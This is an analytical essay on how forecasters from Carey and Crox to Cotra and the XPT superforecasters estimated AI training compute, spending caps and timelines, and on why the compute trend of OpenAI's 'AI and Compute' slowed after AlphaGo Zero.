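Rohin Shah, who wrote a weekly summary of AI safety research, replied the same month in *Alignment Newsletter 38* (Shah, 2018). He thought the right conclusion depends on how a person forecasts AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs a fixed amount of compute, estimated from the brain, should expect it sooner, because the world is approaching that amount faster than they knew. Someone who extrapolates from the progress of AI systems does not use compute, so the chart should change their forecast little. If anything, they should expect AGI slightly later, for Garfinkel's reasons.

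Carey and Garfinkel accepted the same spending limit but drew very different lessons from it, because Carey was asking how much compute the money would buy before it ran out and Garfinkel was asking how long recent progress could continue.

*Alignment Newsletter 38* also covers a post by Kythe, who doubted that compute was holding AI back. Kythe pointed out that researchers often skipped known ways of training faster and chose their systems' settings by trying a whole grid of combinations, which wastes compute. If compute was plentiful, laboratories had less reason to keep paying for more, and the trend could end before anyone reached a spending ceiling. Kythe added that the gains from moving from ordinary processors to GPUs, and then to specialized chips such as TPUs, probably could not be repeated.

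Shah did not think the waste proved much. Academic researchers used compute carelessly because they expected new ideas to matter more than scale, and their favorite image-recognition test needed about four orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaGo. On large unsolved problems, Shah expected researchers to be more careful, as DeepMind had been when it tuned AlphaGo. Shah did not comment on the hardware argument.

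### Crox: enough compute before the limit

John Crox's essay *On AI and Compute* (2019) tries to make the case that Garfinkel thought so difficult to make. Crox reused Carey's calculation but moved the starting point to March 2019, almost a year and a half after AlphaGo Zero. He found that large companies could keep up the doubling for about 2.5 more years, until the autumn of 2021. Correcting Carey's algebra gives 2.1 to 2.8 years, so 2.5 was a good estimate.

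Crox's answer assumes that the trend had continued since AlphaGo Zero, and he admitted he had no good data on that. Companies might have been reluctant to take money from other research to pay for AI, in which case growth had already slowed. But Amazon and Google were increasing their total research budgets, which would raise the limit on AI spending.

Crox disagreed with Carey mainly about the brain. Carey's estimates were for simulating a physical brain, while Crox thought the useful question was how much computation the brain achieves, however its cells do it. One way to estimate this is to compare part of the brain with software that does the same job, such as the retina with machine vision, and scale up to the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had collected estimates of this kind, and Crox settled on 10^16, a hundredth of Carey's median.

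The two milestones are then much closer:

| Milestone | At 10^18 operations a second (petaflop/s-days) | At 10^16 operations a second (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 18-year childhood | 6.6 million | 66,000 |
| 285 years of Go | 104 million | 1.0 million |
| Most a company could afford, on the corrected figures | 7.3 million to 42 million | 7.3 million to 42 million |

Carey estimated that a company could reach only the first milestone, while Crox estimated that it could pass both with at least seven times as much compute as it needed. Crox's conclusion would still hold even if the company's ceiling had been several times too high.

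Crox expected the trend to reach the childhood milestone in late 2019, with a project costing about $700 million. Crox calculated this cost by multiplying Carey's figure of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero by 100 and assuming that costs halve every four years. The factor of 100 is rounded up, as the milestone of 66,000 petaflop/s-days is only 35 times the compute AlphaGo Zero used. On trend, a run of that size would have cost about $270 million and taken place in April 2019, about when Crox was writing. Crox also predicted that a project of this size would happen within five years even if growth slowed.

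This covers the first two steps of the argument Garfinkel had in mind, but not the third. Crox accepted that companies might have enough compute and still have to wait for better algorithms. During the wait, costs would keep falling and more organizations could afford to try. Crox thought this should worry people who work on AI safety, because software breakthroughs are harder to foresee and monitor than hardware purchases.

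One reader of the *On AI and Compute* essay objected to the milestones because a human child starts with a brain that has already evolved, while AI researchers first have to search for a good design. Training an AI system therefore resembles evolution as well as childhood, and a compute estimate based on one human lifetime leaves out the search. The reader thought that only the evolution milestone gave a reliable upper bound, and that AGI might come far sooner, depending on how much human foresight could shorten the search.

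Another reader questioned Carey and Crox's assumption that chips get cheaper independently of AI spending. This reader thought that demand from AI would lead manufacturers to design specialized chips, after some delay. Crox had suggested the opposite in a footnote, saying that without a large consumer market, AI companies might have to pay for the development of such chips themselves. If demand did speed up progress and price-performance doubled every year, spending would take 4.3 years to rise from $10 million to $20 billion, less than a year longer than the 3.4 years it would take with a tenfold gain in ten years.

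### Can anyone see how capable AI is?

Crox expressed his disagreement with Garfinkel through a formula in which an AI system's capability is its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. OpenAI's chart showed that compute was much higher than people had thought. Crox understood Garfinkel to mean that if people had judged capability correctly, the algorithms must be worse than they had thought. But if nobody could judge capability precisely, it might be higher than people had thought. Crox agreed that people should first revise their estimate of the algorithms, but saw some room to revise their estimate of capability too.

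A commenter asked whether Crox would agree with Garfinkel if progress toward human-level AI were easy to measure. In the commenter's example, people knew that AI would reach human level once it could master a set of Atari games from only 10,000 samples of play. Crox said yes, provided that people had also known how well AI did on that measure, and how fast it was improving, before OpenAI published its chart. But Crox doubted that anyone could find such a measure, since a system might pass the Atari test without being able to do much else.

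The commenter replied that researchers already have a weak form of it, because they consider more than how impressive a result looks. When Uber's Go-Explore program got a very high score on Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, many researchers were unmoved because of the assumptions built into the method. The commenter trusted forecasts based on such judgments more than forecasts based only on compute, but thought that people who had made them without knowing how fast compute was growing should now expect AGI later. Crox had less confidence in personal impressions of progress, and the exchange ended there.

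Garfinkel and Crox agreed on the logic but differed on how well an expert can judge progress. Garfinkel's inference works for a forecaster who had a fairly accurate view of recent progress but was wrong about its cause. It is much weaker for someone who, like Crox, never trusted their own view of progress.

A third commenter asked what it means to revise algorithms downward, since the rate at which capability rises with compute is little evidence of how good current algorithms are. This problem comes partly from the formula. Algorithms were improving while compute was growing, so we can't tell from the total progress how much each contributed. Garfinkel's own claim, about the return on additional compute, was narrower and does not need the formula.

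### Pesenti's limit

VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) reports a July talk in which Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice president for AI, cited OpenAI's analysis and said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for an experiment. He expected them to keep using more, but not ten times more every year, so more of the progress would have to come from better software. On the day of the talk, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University introduced Pluribus, a poker program that could compete with top professionals after training on $150 of cloud computing.

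In December 2019, Pesenti told Wired that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and that one might now cost seven figures, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*. He said the cost would not reach nine or 10 figures because "it's not possible, nobody can afford that". He thought AI had already hit the wall in many areas.

A nine-figure sum is at least $100 million, or half a percent of the research budget that Carey assumed a company could spend. The table shows when the trend, starting from $5 million in May 2018, would have reached each sum these authors mentioned.

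| Sum | Source | Years from May 2018 | Date on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Pesenti, nine figures | 1.4 to 1.6 | September to December 2019 |
| $1 billion | Pesenti, ten figures | 2.4 to 2.8 | October 2020 to March 2021 |
| $20 billion | Carey and Crox, a company's research budget | 3.7 to 4.4 | February to October 2022 |
| $1 trillion | OpenAI, the world's hardware budget | 5.5 to 6.5 | November 2023 to November 2024 |

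The lowest and highest sums differ by a factor of 10,000, but the dates are only four to five years apart.

Pesenti was wrong about what companies would pay. Based on Epoch AI's ranges, the final run of GPT-4.5 cost roughly $400 million, which is nine figures. His doubts about the pace were better founded, and his own seven-figure number is some evidence for them. If costs had followed the trend for the 19 months after May 2018, they would have risen about 20- to 30-fold, for example from $5 million a run to between $90 million and $155 million. But in December 2019 Pesenti still gave a seven-figure cost, as OpenAI had. He may not have known what other companies were spending, and he may have meant the cost of using the hardware, not of buying it. If the two figures are comparable, though, the cost of the largest experiments had hardly grown since OpenAI published its chart.

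## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 spending assumptions: $1 billion in 2025, then slower growth up to 1% of GDP

Unlike a spending-limit calculation, a compute-anchored forecast needs a budget for every year, including the years after rapid growth ends. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, chose yearly budgets for *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report that estimates when transformative AI (TAI) will become affordable.

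Cotra compared the compute needed to train a transformative model with the compute that a project could buy. Epoch AI explains a transformative model as a single model that would amount to transformative AI (TAI) once many copies of it were running. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one from biology, for example from the computation that a human brain performs or that evolution took, and assumed that better algorithms would reduce it over time. The compute that a project could buy is price-performance multiplied by willingness to spend. The probability that TAI is affordable in a given year is the probability that a project could buy more compute than the training needs. The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

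For 2025, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The hypotheses she found most plausible had median requirements between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. Most of the report is about this requirement, and she settled the other inputs more quickly. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced the report, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

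### From $1 million to $1 billion in five years

Cotra started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, whose final training run she considered the most expensive in any published paper. She estimated that the run used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. She guessed that companies had already trained unpublished models, perhaps for products such as Google Translate, that were two to eight times larger and cost $2 million to $8 million. Her main passages on spending appear in the notes to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023).

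Cotra priced compute at the rental rate of Nvidia's V100 chip, about $1 an hour, and assumed that training used a third of the chip's peak speed of about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At that rate, a dollar buys 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP and AlphaStar costs about $870,000, close to the $1 million figure.

Carey had put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, which used slightly more compute, at $10 million, but that figure also included earlier experiments and was based partly on the purchase price of the hardware. Cotra counted only the cost of renting chips for the final run.

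From there, Cotra expected the cost of the largest run to double every six months for five years, a thousandfold increase, and reach $1 billion in 2025. She thought this was consistent with the recent pace of spending and with the resources of companies such as Google. She also thought several companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced little more than promising research results.

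The six-month doubling time assumes that growth starts from AlphaStar. If someone had already spent $8 million on an unpublished model, reaching $1 billion in five years would take only seven doublings, or one every 8.6 months. Cotra also thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. This is again a doubling every six months, but from a higher starting point, and it would reach $1 billion in the autumn of 2023. To reach $1 billion only at the start of 2025, growth would have to slow after 2021 to a doubling every ten months.

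Cotra assumed somewhat slower growth in spending than Carey had extrapolated. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment doubled every four to five months. At that rate, it would have risen from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2023. Both rates were faster than any growth seen in published work since 2017, because AlphaStar had needed no more compute than AlphaGo Zero.

### From $1 billion to 1% of GDP

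Cotra assumed that after 2025, spending would grow much more slowly, doubling about every two years. She got this rate by estimating what a company could spend in 2040 and working backwards.

Cotra assumed that a company had already completed a $1 billion run and had a chance to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. The market value of such companies was about ten times their cash. Cotra thought that a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving. Altogether, one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by 2040. Companies can also sell shares, and in June 2026 Alphabet announced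 plans to raise up to $80 billion that way for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026).

Cotra expected a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run. Cash of $100 billion plus the borrowing makes $200 billion to $600 billion. Dividing that by 2 to 10 gives $20 billion to $300 billion for the final run, and Cotra chose $100 billion.

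Going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, but doubling exactly every two years would give $181 billion in 2040. Hadshar, whose post Cotra reviewed, lists the model's input as 2.5 years, which would give only $64 billion.

Spending grows this way until a single run costs 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and then grows with that economy at 3% a year. Cotra based this cap on the Manhattan Project, which she estimated had cost 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo program, at 3.6% over its four peak years. She thought TAI would be worth more than either, so she assumed a government might spend 1% of GDP a year on it for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, the run costs 1%.

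The figure for Apollo, an average of 0.9% of GDP a year over four years, looks too high. An average can't be higher than the peak, and Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the program's peak at 0.8%, while Carey had put NASA's entire budget at 0.55% in its peak year. But Cotra was already rounding up because of TAI's importance, so a lower figure for Apollo might not have changed her cap, though it would have made the cap look more generous.

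Carey's $200 billion for 1% of US GDP in 2018 becomes about $246 billion in 2025 if the economy grows 3% a year. That is 7.9 doublings above $1 billion. Spending gains half a doubling a year and the cap moves up by 0.04, so:

7.9 ÷ (0.5 − 0.04) ≈ 17 years

Spending therefore reaches the cap in about 2042, at a little over $400 billion for one run. If spending doubles every 2.3 years, it reaches the cap in 2045, and if it doubles every 2.5 years, in 2047. These dates assume steady growth up to the cap. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series on the role of compute in AI forecasts, explains that the model uses a curve that flattens as it approaches its maximum. Spending in the model thus slows somewhat earlier.

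Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* reaches 1% of US GDP at nearly the same date as Cotra's forecast. It starts with a $380 million training run in 2025 and has the cost double every 18 months. The cost passes $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062. The dates are close because the lower starting cost and faster growth, compared with Cotra's, roughly cancel out.

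Between 2020 and 2052, Cotra's median year, the largest budget grows about 500,000-fold, from $1 million to $550 billion, while the compute that a dollar buys grows about 5,500-fold. Larger budgets therefore do more than cheaper chips to make TAI affordable in the model. Most of their contribution comes early, because the budget grows 1,000-fold in the five years to 2025 and 550-fold in the following 27 years.

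### What Carey's pace would have changed

If spending had grown at Carey's pace after 2025 instead of slowing down, it would have risen from Cotra's $1 billion to 1% of GDP in two and a half to three years, between mid-2027 and early 2028. If spending had grown at that pace from AlphaStar's $1 million in 2020, one run would have cost 1% of GDP by 2025 or 2026.

In 2030, Cotra's budget for the largest run is $5.7 billion, and the cap is $285 billion. A project spending at the cap would have 50 times as much compute, an amount that Cotra did not expect until about 2036. The model's probability for 2030, about 8%, would therefore be higher.

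But the median would hardly move. It falls in 2052, ten years after spending reaches the cap under Cotra's assumptions. By then, Carey's pace would lead to the same budget as Cotra's, and so to the same probability that TAI is affordable. The speed of growth would affect the median only if spending grew too slowly to reach the cap by 2052.

The size of the cap has a modest effect too. After 2042, growth in affordable compute comes almost entirely from chips, whose compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms, which halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years. If both continue at those rates, they make up for a halving of the cap in 13 to 18 months. A cap one-fifth as large, at 0.2% of GDP, would cause a delay of about three years.

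### What Cotra took from earlier work

Carey and Cotra both compared AI with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and both arrived at 1% of GDP. Carey published this cap two years before Cotra, but she may not have taken it from him. None of the spending passages that Hadshar quotes cites Carey, and the details of the two arguments differ.

| | Carey (2018) | Cotra (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | nearly 1% of one year's GDP, spent over three years | 1.7% of one year's GDP, spent over five years |
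| Apollo program | 0.55% of GDP in the peak year | 3.6% of one year's GDP, spent over four years |
| What a company can spend | yearly research budget, $20 billion | cash plus borrowing, hundreds of billions of dollars |
| What 1% of GDP pays for | a whole experiment | the final run, about a fifth of the project's cost |

If Cotra had borrowed the cap, she would probably have used the same historical figures, or at least the same way of counting. Her 1% cap also allows much more spending. By her accounting, a government that pays for a training run at the cap spends 5% of a year's GDP on the project, five times Carey's limit. The companies in her forecast pass Carey's $20 billion ceiling in about 2033 and continue to increase their spending.

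The comparison with the two projects was also common at the time. Another 2020 paper, about a government racing to build AGI, used the same pair and arrived at 0.4% of GDP, or roughly $80 billion a year. *Transformative AI and Compute* discusses Cotra's cap and Carey's range of 3.5 to 10 years one after the other. It notes that both assume a megaproject at 1% of GDP, but does not suggest that one came from the other. The best explanation for the shared figure is that Carey and Cotra reasoned alike.

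OpenAI's *AI and compute* is much more likely to have influenced the forecast. Hadshar names it as the basis for the "recent pace" that Cotra thought would lead to a $1 billion run by 2025. Cotra also wrote that her report emerged from discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei had co-written OpenAI's post. She added that her conclusions did not necessarily represent either adviser's views.

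But OpenAI had measured operations, not dollars. In dollars, its trend becomes Carey's doubling every four to five months. Hadshar's summary omits this conversion and describes OpenAI's finding as a 3.6-month doubling in the cost of the largest runs. Cotra's six-month doubling time is longer than either figure, so she did not simply extend OpenAI's trend. She seems to have used it to check that $1 billion was plausible.

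### The superforecasters' $35 million

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) to forecast existential and catastrophic risks. One question was how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions relevant to Cotra's model.

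The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2024 was $35 million, about a thirtieth of what Cotra expected for 2025. Their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that this cost doubles every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Even the most aggressive version, which uses their 95th percentiles, reaches $1 billion only in 2050, 25 years later than Cotra assumed.

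| Year | Cotra, doubling every two years | Carey's pace after 2025, with Cotra's cap | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $35 million (end of 2024) |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $285 billion | $57 million |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $383 billion | $130 million |
| 2050 | $515 billion | $515 billion | $300 million |

The superforecasters' figures for 2030 and 2040 in this table assume steady growth between 2024 and 2050. On that path, spending would not reach 1% of GDP until late in the 22nd century.

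Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into Cotra's model but left Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement unchanged. The "most aggressive" and "most conservative" rows combine the superforecasters' extreme answers on spending, chips and algorithms.

| Inputs | Largest run, 2024 or 2025 | Doubling time of spending | Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | Median date of TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
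| Cotra | $1 billion | 2.5 years | 46% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | $70 million | 6.7 years | 32% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | $35 million | 8.4 years | 20% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | $10 million | 11.2 years | 7% | after 2100 |

The median moves 40 years later. Hadshar found that the largest single cause was the doubling time of spending. The other main cause was the price of compute, which halved every 4.1 years in the superforecasters' figures rather than every 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, which made the date slightly earlier. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* gives little weight to the tournament's view of compute prices because its near-term forecasts already looked wrong. It adopts the most aggressive halving time, 2.6 years, which almost removes the disagreement with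 Cotra about compute prices but leaves the one about spending.

To forecast spending, most superforecasters started from the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra and the few superforecasters who agreed with her started from what companies and governments could afford and asked how quickly spending would reach that level.

One team argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years. Another calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion if the old trend had continued, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost $4.6 million. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text, and the possibility that future AI systems would consist of many small models trained separately.

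One team used Carey's calculation as a reason to expect low spending. The team cited a post by AI Impacts for the claim that the trend could last only a few more years, because the largest experiment would cost $200 billion five to six years after 2018. Those figures are Carey's ceiling and duration for the US government. But $200 billion is more than 5,000 times the superforecasters' median for 2024. Carey's result rules out tenfold growth every year for much longer, though it is compatible with spending that triples every year for most of a decade.

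When Hadshar published the comparison in July 2023, less than a year after the tournament closed, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run had already passed the tournament's median forecast for the end of 2024. Cotra's $1 billion was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI has since put the cost of the most advanced models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, below Cotra's figure but much closer to it than to $35 million.

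Some of the gap may come from the wording. Cotra was forecasting the most expensive run of any kind, including secret ones, which she thought might be two to eight times larger than anything published. The tournament's question also covered unreleased models, but the superforecasters didn't mention them in their explanations. Multiplying their median by two to eight gives $70 million to $280 million, and the upper end is close to the $300 million that Cotra used in her conservative forecast.

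With the superforecasters' median forecasts as inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%, although the question defined TAI by world economic growth of more than 15% in a year. Most of their skepticism must therefore come from something other than spending, such as doubt that enough compute would produce TAI at all.

One commenter thought these inputs mattered less than the compute requirement, which the tournament had not asked about. The commenter kept Cotra's spending figures but replaced her distribution for the requirement with a lower one they found reasonable, which moved the median to around 2030. With a requirement that low, only the first few years of Cotra's budgets matter, and the cap of 1% of GDP is irrelevant.

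### Objections to the cap

Readers of Cotra's report also questioned whether the limit should be based on the largest national economy. One pointed out that multinational companies might pay for the largest runs, and that their fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any single country's. This reader estimated that a global cap would allow two or three more doublings, which would take four to six years at Cotra's rate.

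The effect on the date of TAI would be smaller. The world economy is about four times as large as that of the United States, so the cap would rise by two doublings. Spending would follow Cotra's original path until 2042, so TAI dates before then would not change. It would then keep rising for about four more years. After that, a project could afford four times as much compute, an increase that cheaper chips and better algorithms would otherwise have supplied in two to three years.

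A later commenter argued that a government could get far more for its 1% than Cotra assumed. In 2023, Nvidia charged about $33,000 for its H100 chip. The commenter guessed, from the size of the chip and the price of a similar gaming card, that the company could break even at $1,500. A government trying to win a race to AGI might force Nvidia to sell near cost, or have its own industry make something comparable. At $1,500 per chip, the same budget would buy 22 times as many chips. That is equivalent to 4.5 doublings of the budget, which would take nine years at Cotra's rate.

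The guess is probably too low, because the H100 uses more expensive memory and packaging than a gaming card. But the general point is sound, because Cotra's cap is in dollars and a government that can set the price of chips has no fixed limit in dollars. The same commenter noted that 1% of US GDP was less than Google's yearly revenue, so private investors might reach the cap without any government. This is consistent with Cotra's argument, since she assumed companies would spend $100 billion on a training run in 2040, about a quarter of the cap for that year.

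The growth rate is more open to objection than the cap, at least for dates before the 2040s. Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Crox later compared such assumptions with real data and found that Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later model, had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms).

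### The 2022 update

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040. But technology companies had lost much of their market value that year, and she now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than before.

She had also found that her compute prices were too high. The A100 was already replacing the V100 in 2020 and offered two to three times as much compute per dollar. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections increase compute per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14. Cotra raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a factor of 9.5.

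At the new prices, $105 million would buy as much compute as $1 billion did in the original forecast. The largest training budget of 2025 could therefore be almost 90% below Cotra's assumption and still buy the compute she expected.

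## When the 3.4-month doubling ended

By the time Cotra chose her budgets in 2020, the growth that Carey had extrapolated had already ended. Alex Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (February 2021) added newer experiments to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. When the growth stopped, the largest runs still cost a tiny fraction of what Carey thought a company could pay.

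### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days according to Carey. The record-size run to compare it with is GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), counts six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The six comes from the same factors of 2 and 3 as in OpenAI's count for AlexNet:

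6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, 1.96 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The compute used in the largest training run had therefore slightly less than doubled in 31 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced 9.2 doublings, a 590-fold increase. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero is wrong by a factor of three, the true change is between a one-third decrease and a sixfold increase, so an error of that size can't explain the shortfall.

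Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, about the same as the $10 million Carey had estimated for AlphaGo Zero. Carey's $20 billion spending ceiling for a company was 1,700 to 4,000 times higher than the GPT-3 estimate. With the algebra corrected, Carey's calculation implies that the largest experiment would cost between $1.1 billion and $3 billion by May 2020.

An earlier calculation put AlphaStar's training compute at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15 times that of AlphaGo Zero, which would have been roughly on trend for early 2019. The calculation assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 versions for 14 days each, on 16 chips per version. Lyzhov replied that the 14 days covered the training of all the versions together. Using the figures in DeepMind's later paper (12 types of agent, 44 days and 32 chips), Lyzhov got 2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to AlphaGo Zero. Another commenter pointed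 out that Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several, and lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Why a larger dataset gives six months

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to early 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had originally charted. A system qualified if, for example, its paper had more than 1,000 citations or it set a new record on an important task. To allow for errors, they multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, and refitted the trend a thousand times. Compute had doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months since, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months.

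An earlier version of the dataset, with 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021, had given a doubling time of 6.2 months. Lennart Heim reported that figure in *Transformative AI and Compute*, and a reader asked why OpenAI's figure was so much shorter. Heim guessed that the systems had been chosen differently for the two analyses and that growth had also slowed.

The 2022 paper tests this by limiting its data to the period OpenAI studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero. It also separates "large-scale" systems, which used far more compute than others of their time, from the rest.

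| Systems | Doubling time, AlexNet to AlphaZero | Doubling time, AlphaZero to February 2022 | Doubling time, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Regular | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 months | 8.7 months | 10.7 months |

For the period OpenAI studied, 31 systems give a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI calculated from 15 systems. OpenAI's small sample made its figure less certain but did not cause the difference. Even with 31 systems, the interval runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that either the choice of period or the mixing of large-scale and regular systems is enough to explain the difference.

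The top row shows slower growth over the whole period than in either part because the fitted trend drops in the middle. The line fitted to the first part ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line fitted to the second part starts at 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much. A single line fitted to both parts is therefore flatter than either of these lines.

The paper's preferred explanation is that in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies began spending much more than the rest of the field on a handful of projects. Seven of these projects fall within OpenAI's period, and their compute doubled every three months. Because they come at the end of the period, they make a fitted line steeper. The compute used to train regular systems grew at about the same pace before and after 2017.

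This explanation fits the later data well, but the division into two groups is partly subjective. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that matched their picks, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

The bottom row of the table, which covers large-scale systems, matters most for a spending limit. Training compute for these systems doubled every 8.7 months after AlphaZero, with an interval of 5 to 15 months. It therefore grew about 2.6-fold a year, compared with the 11.5-fold implied by OpenAI's trend. The well-known six-month figure describes notable systems in general.

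### Where the line starts

How far GPT-3 fell behind the trend depends on where the trend line starts. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a report with the same title as OpenAI's post, *AI and Compute*. Their fitted line also doubles every 3.4 months, but it reaches only 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release, while a line starting from AlphaGo Zero reaches 1.1 million.

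Lyzhov's estimate, which falls between the two, is that staying on the trend in February 2021 would have taken a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The table extends that estimate back to May 2020 and adds a line that starts from AlexNet.

| Trend line | Compute on trend in May 2020 (petaflop/s-days) | Size relative to GPT-3 | GPT-3's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
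| From AlphaGo Zero | 1.1 million | 300 times | 28 months |
| From AlexNet | 750,000 | 200 times | 26 months |
| Lyzhov | 68,000 | 19 times | 14 months |
| Lohn and Musser | 20,000 | 5.5 times | 8 months |

All four lines have the same slope and differ only in height. Extended back to October 2017, Lohn and Musser's line is at only 34 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used 55 times as much, and OpenAI's estimate for Google's 2016 translation system was already 79 petaflop/s-days. A line fitted to many systems runs through the middle of them, so the record-holders lie above it.

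AlexNet was also far above the line through the middle of the field, by a factor of nearly 40, so AlphaGo Zero was not an isolated exception. A 3.4-month doubling that starts from AlexNet reaches about 1,300 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, not far below AlphaGo Zero's 1,860. From record to record, growth kept up the full pace until AlphaGo Zero and then almost stopped. Comparing GPT-3, itself a record, with the line hides most of this slowdown and makes GPT-3 look only a little late.

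Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, although they also thought a slowdown might have begun. The first statement is hard to defend because, by their own figures, GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 19.2 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months.

The choice of trend line also affects a spending-limit calculation. If Carey's calculation had started from a point 55 times lower than AlphaGo Zero, a company would have reached its spending ceiling about two years later. That is a larger shift than Carey's whole range of assumptions about chip prices produced.

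### Why growth slowed

Part of the explanation is that AlphaGo Zero was an unusual system. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI studied models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. It left out AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Without them, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Including them lowers that rate to 3.3-fold and makes growth before 2018 look faster.

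Even after leaving them out, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018, although it could have begun anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. The training compute of frontier models released before mid-2020 had grown 6.9-fold a year. The unusual starting run therefore partly explains why the slowdown was so sharp, but there would have been one anyway.

Sevilla and colleagues found a smaller effect among record-setting systems from 2016 to 2022. Their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two AlphaGo programs and 7.5 months without them. Removing the two programs increases the number of records from seven to nine, because other systems no longer have to exceed AlphaGo Zero's training compute to count.

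A second explanation is that it became harder to use more chips on one run. Games of Go are easy to spread across machines, because each machine can play separate games without communicating much with the others. The chips training a large language model have to keep passing results to one another, and at large scale this traffic can delay the computation. Lohn and Musser give the example of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 model. Each copy of it occupied 280 GPUs, with every layer split across eight of them. They considered the traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

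Epoch AI offers a similar account. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware laboratories could get, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, or 116 petaflop/s-days, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to build. Epoch AI calls this explanation plausible but says it does not have enough information to tell what caused the slowdown.

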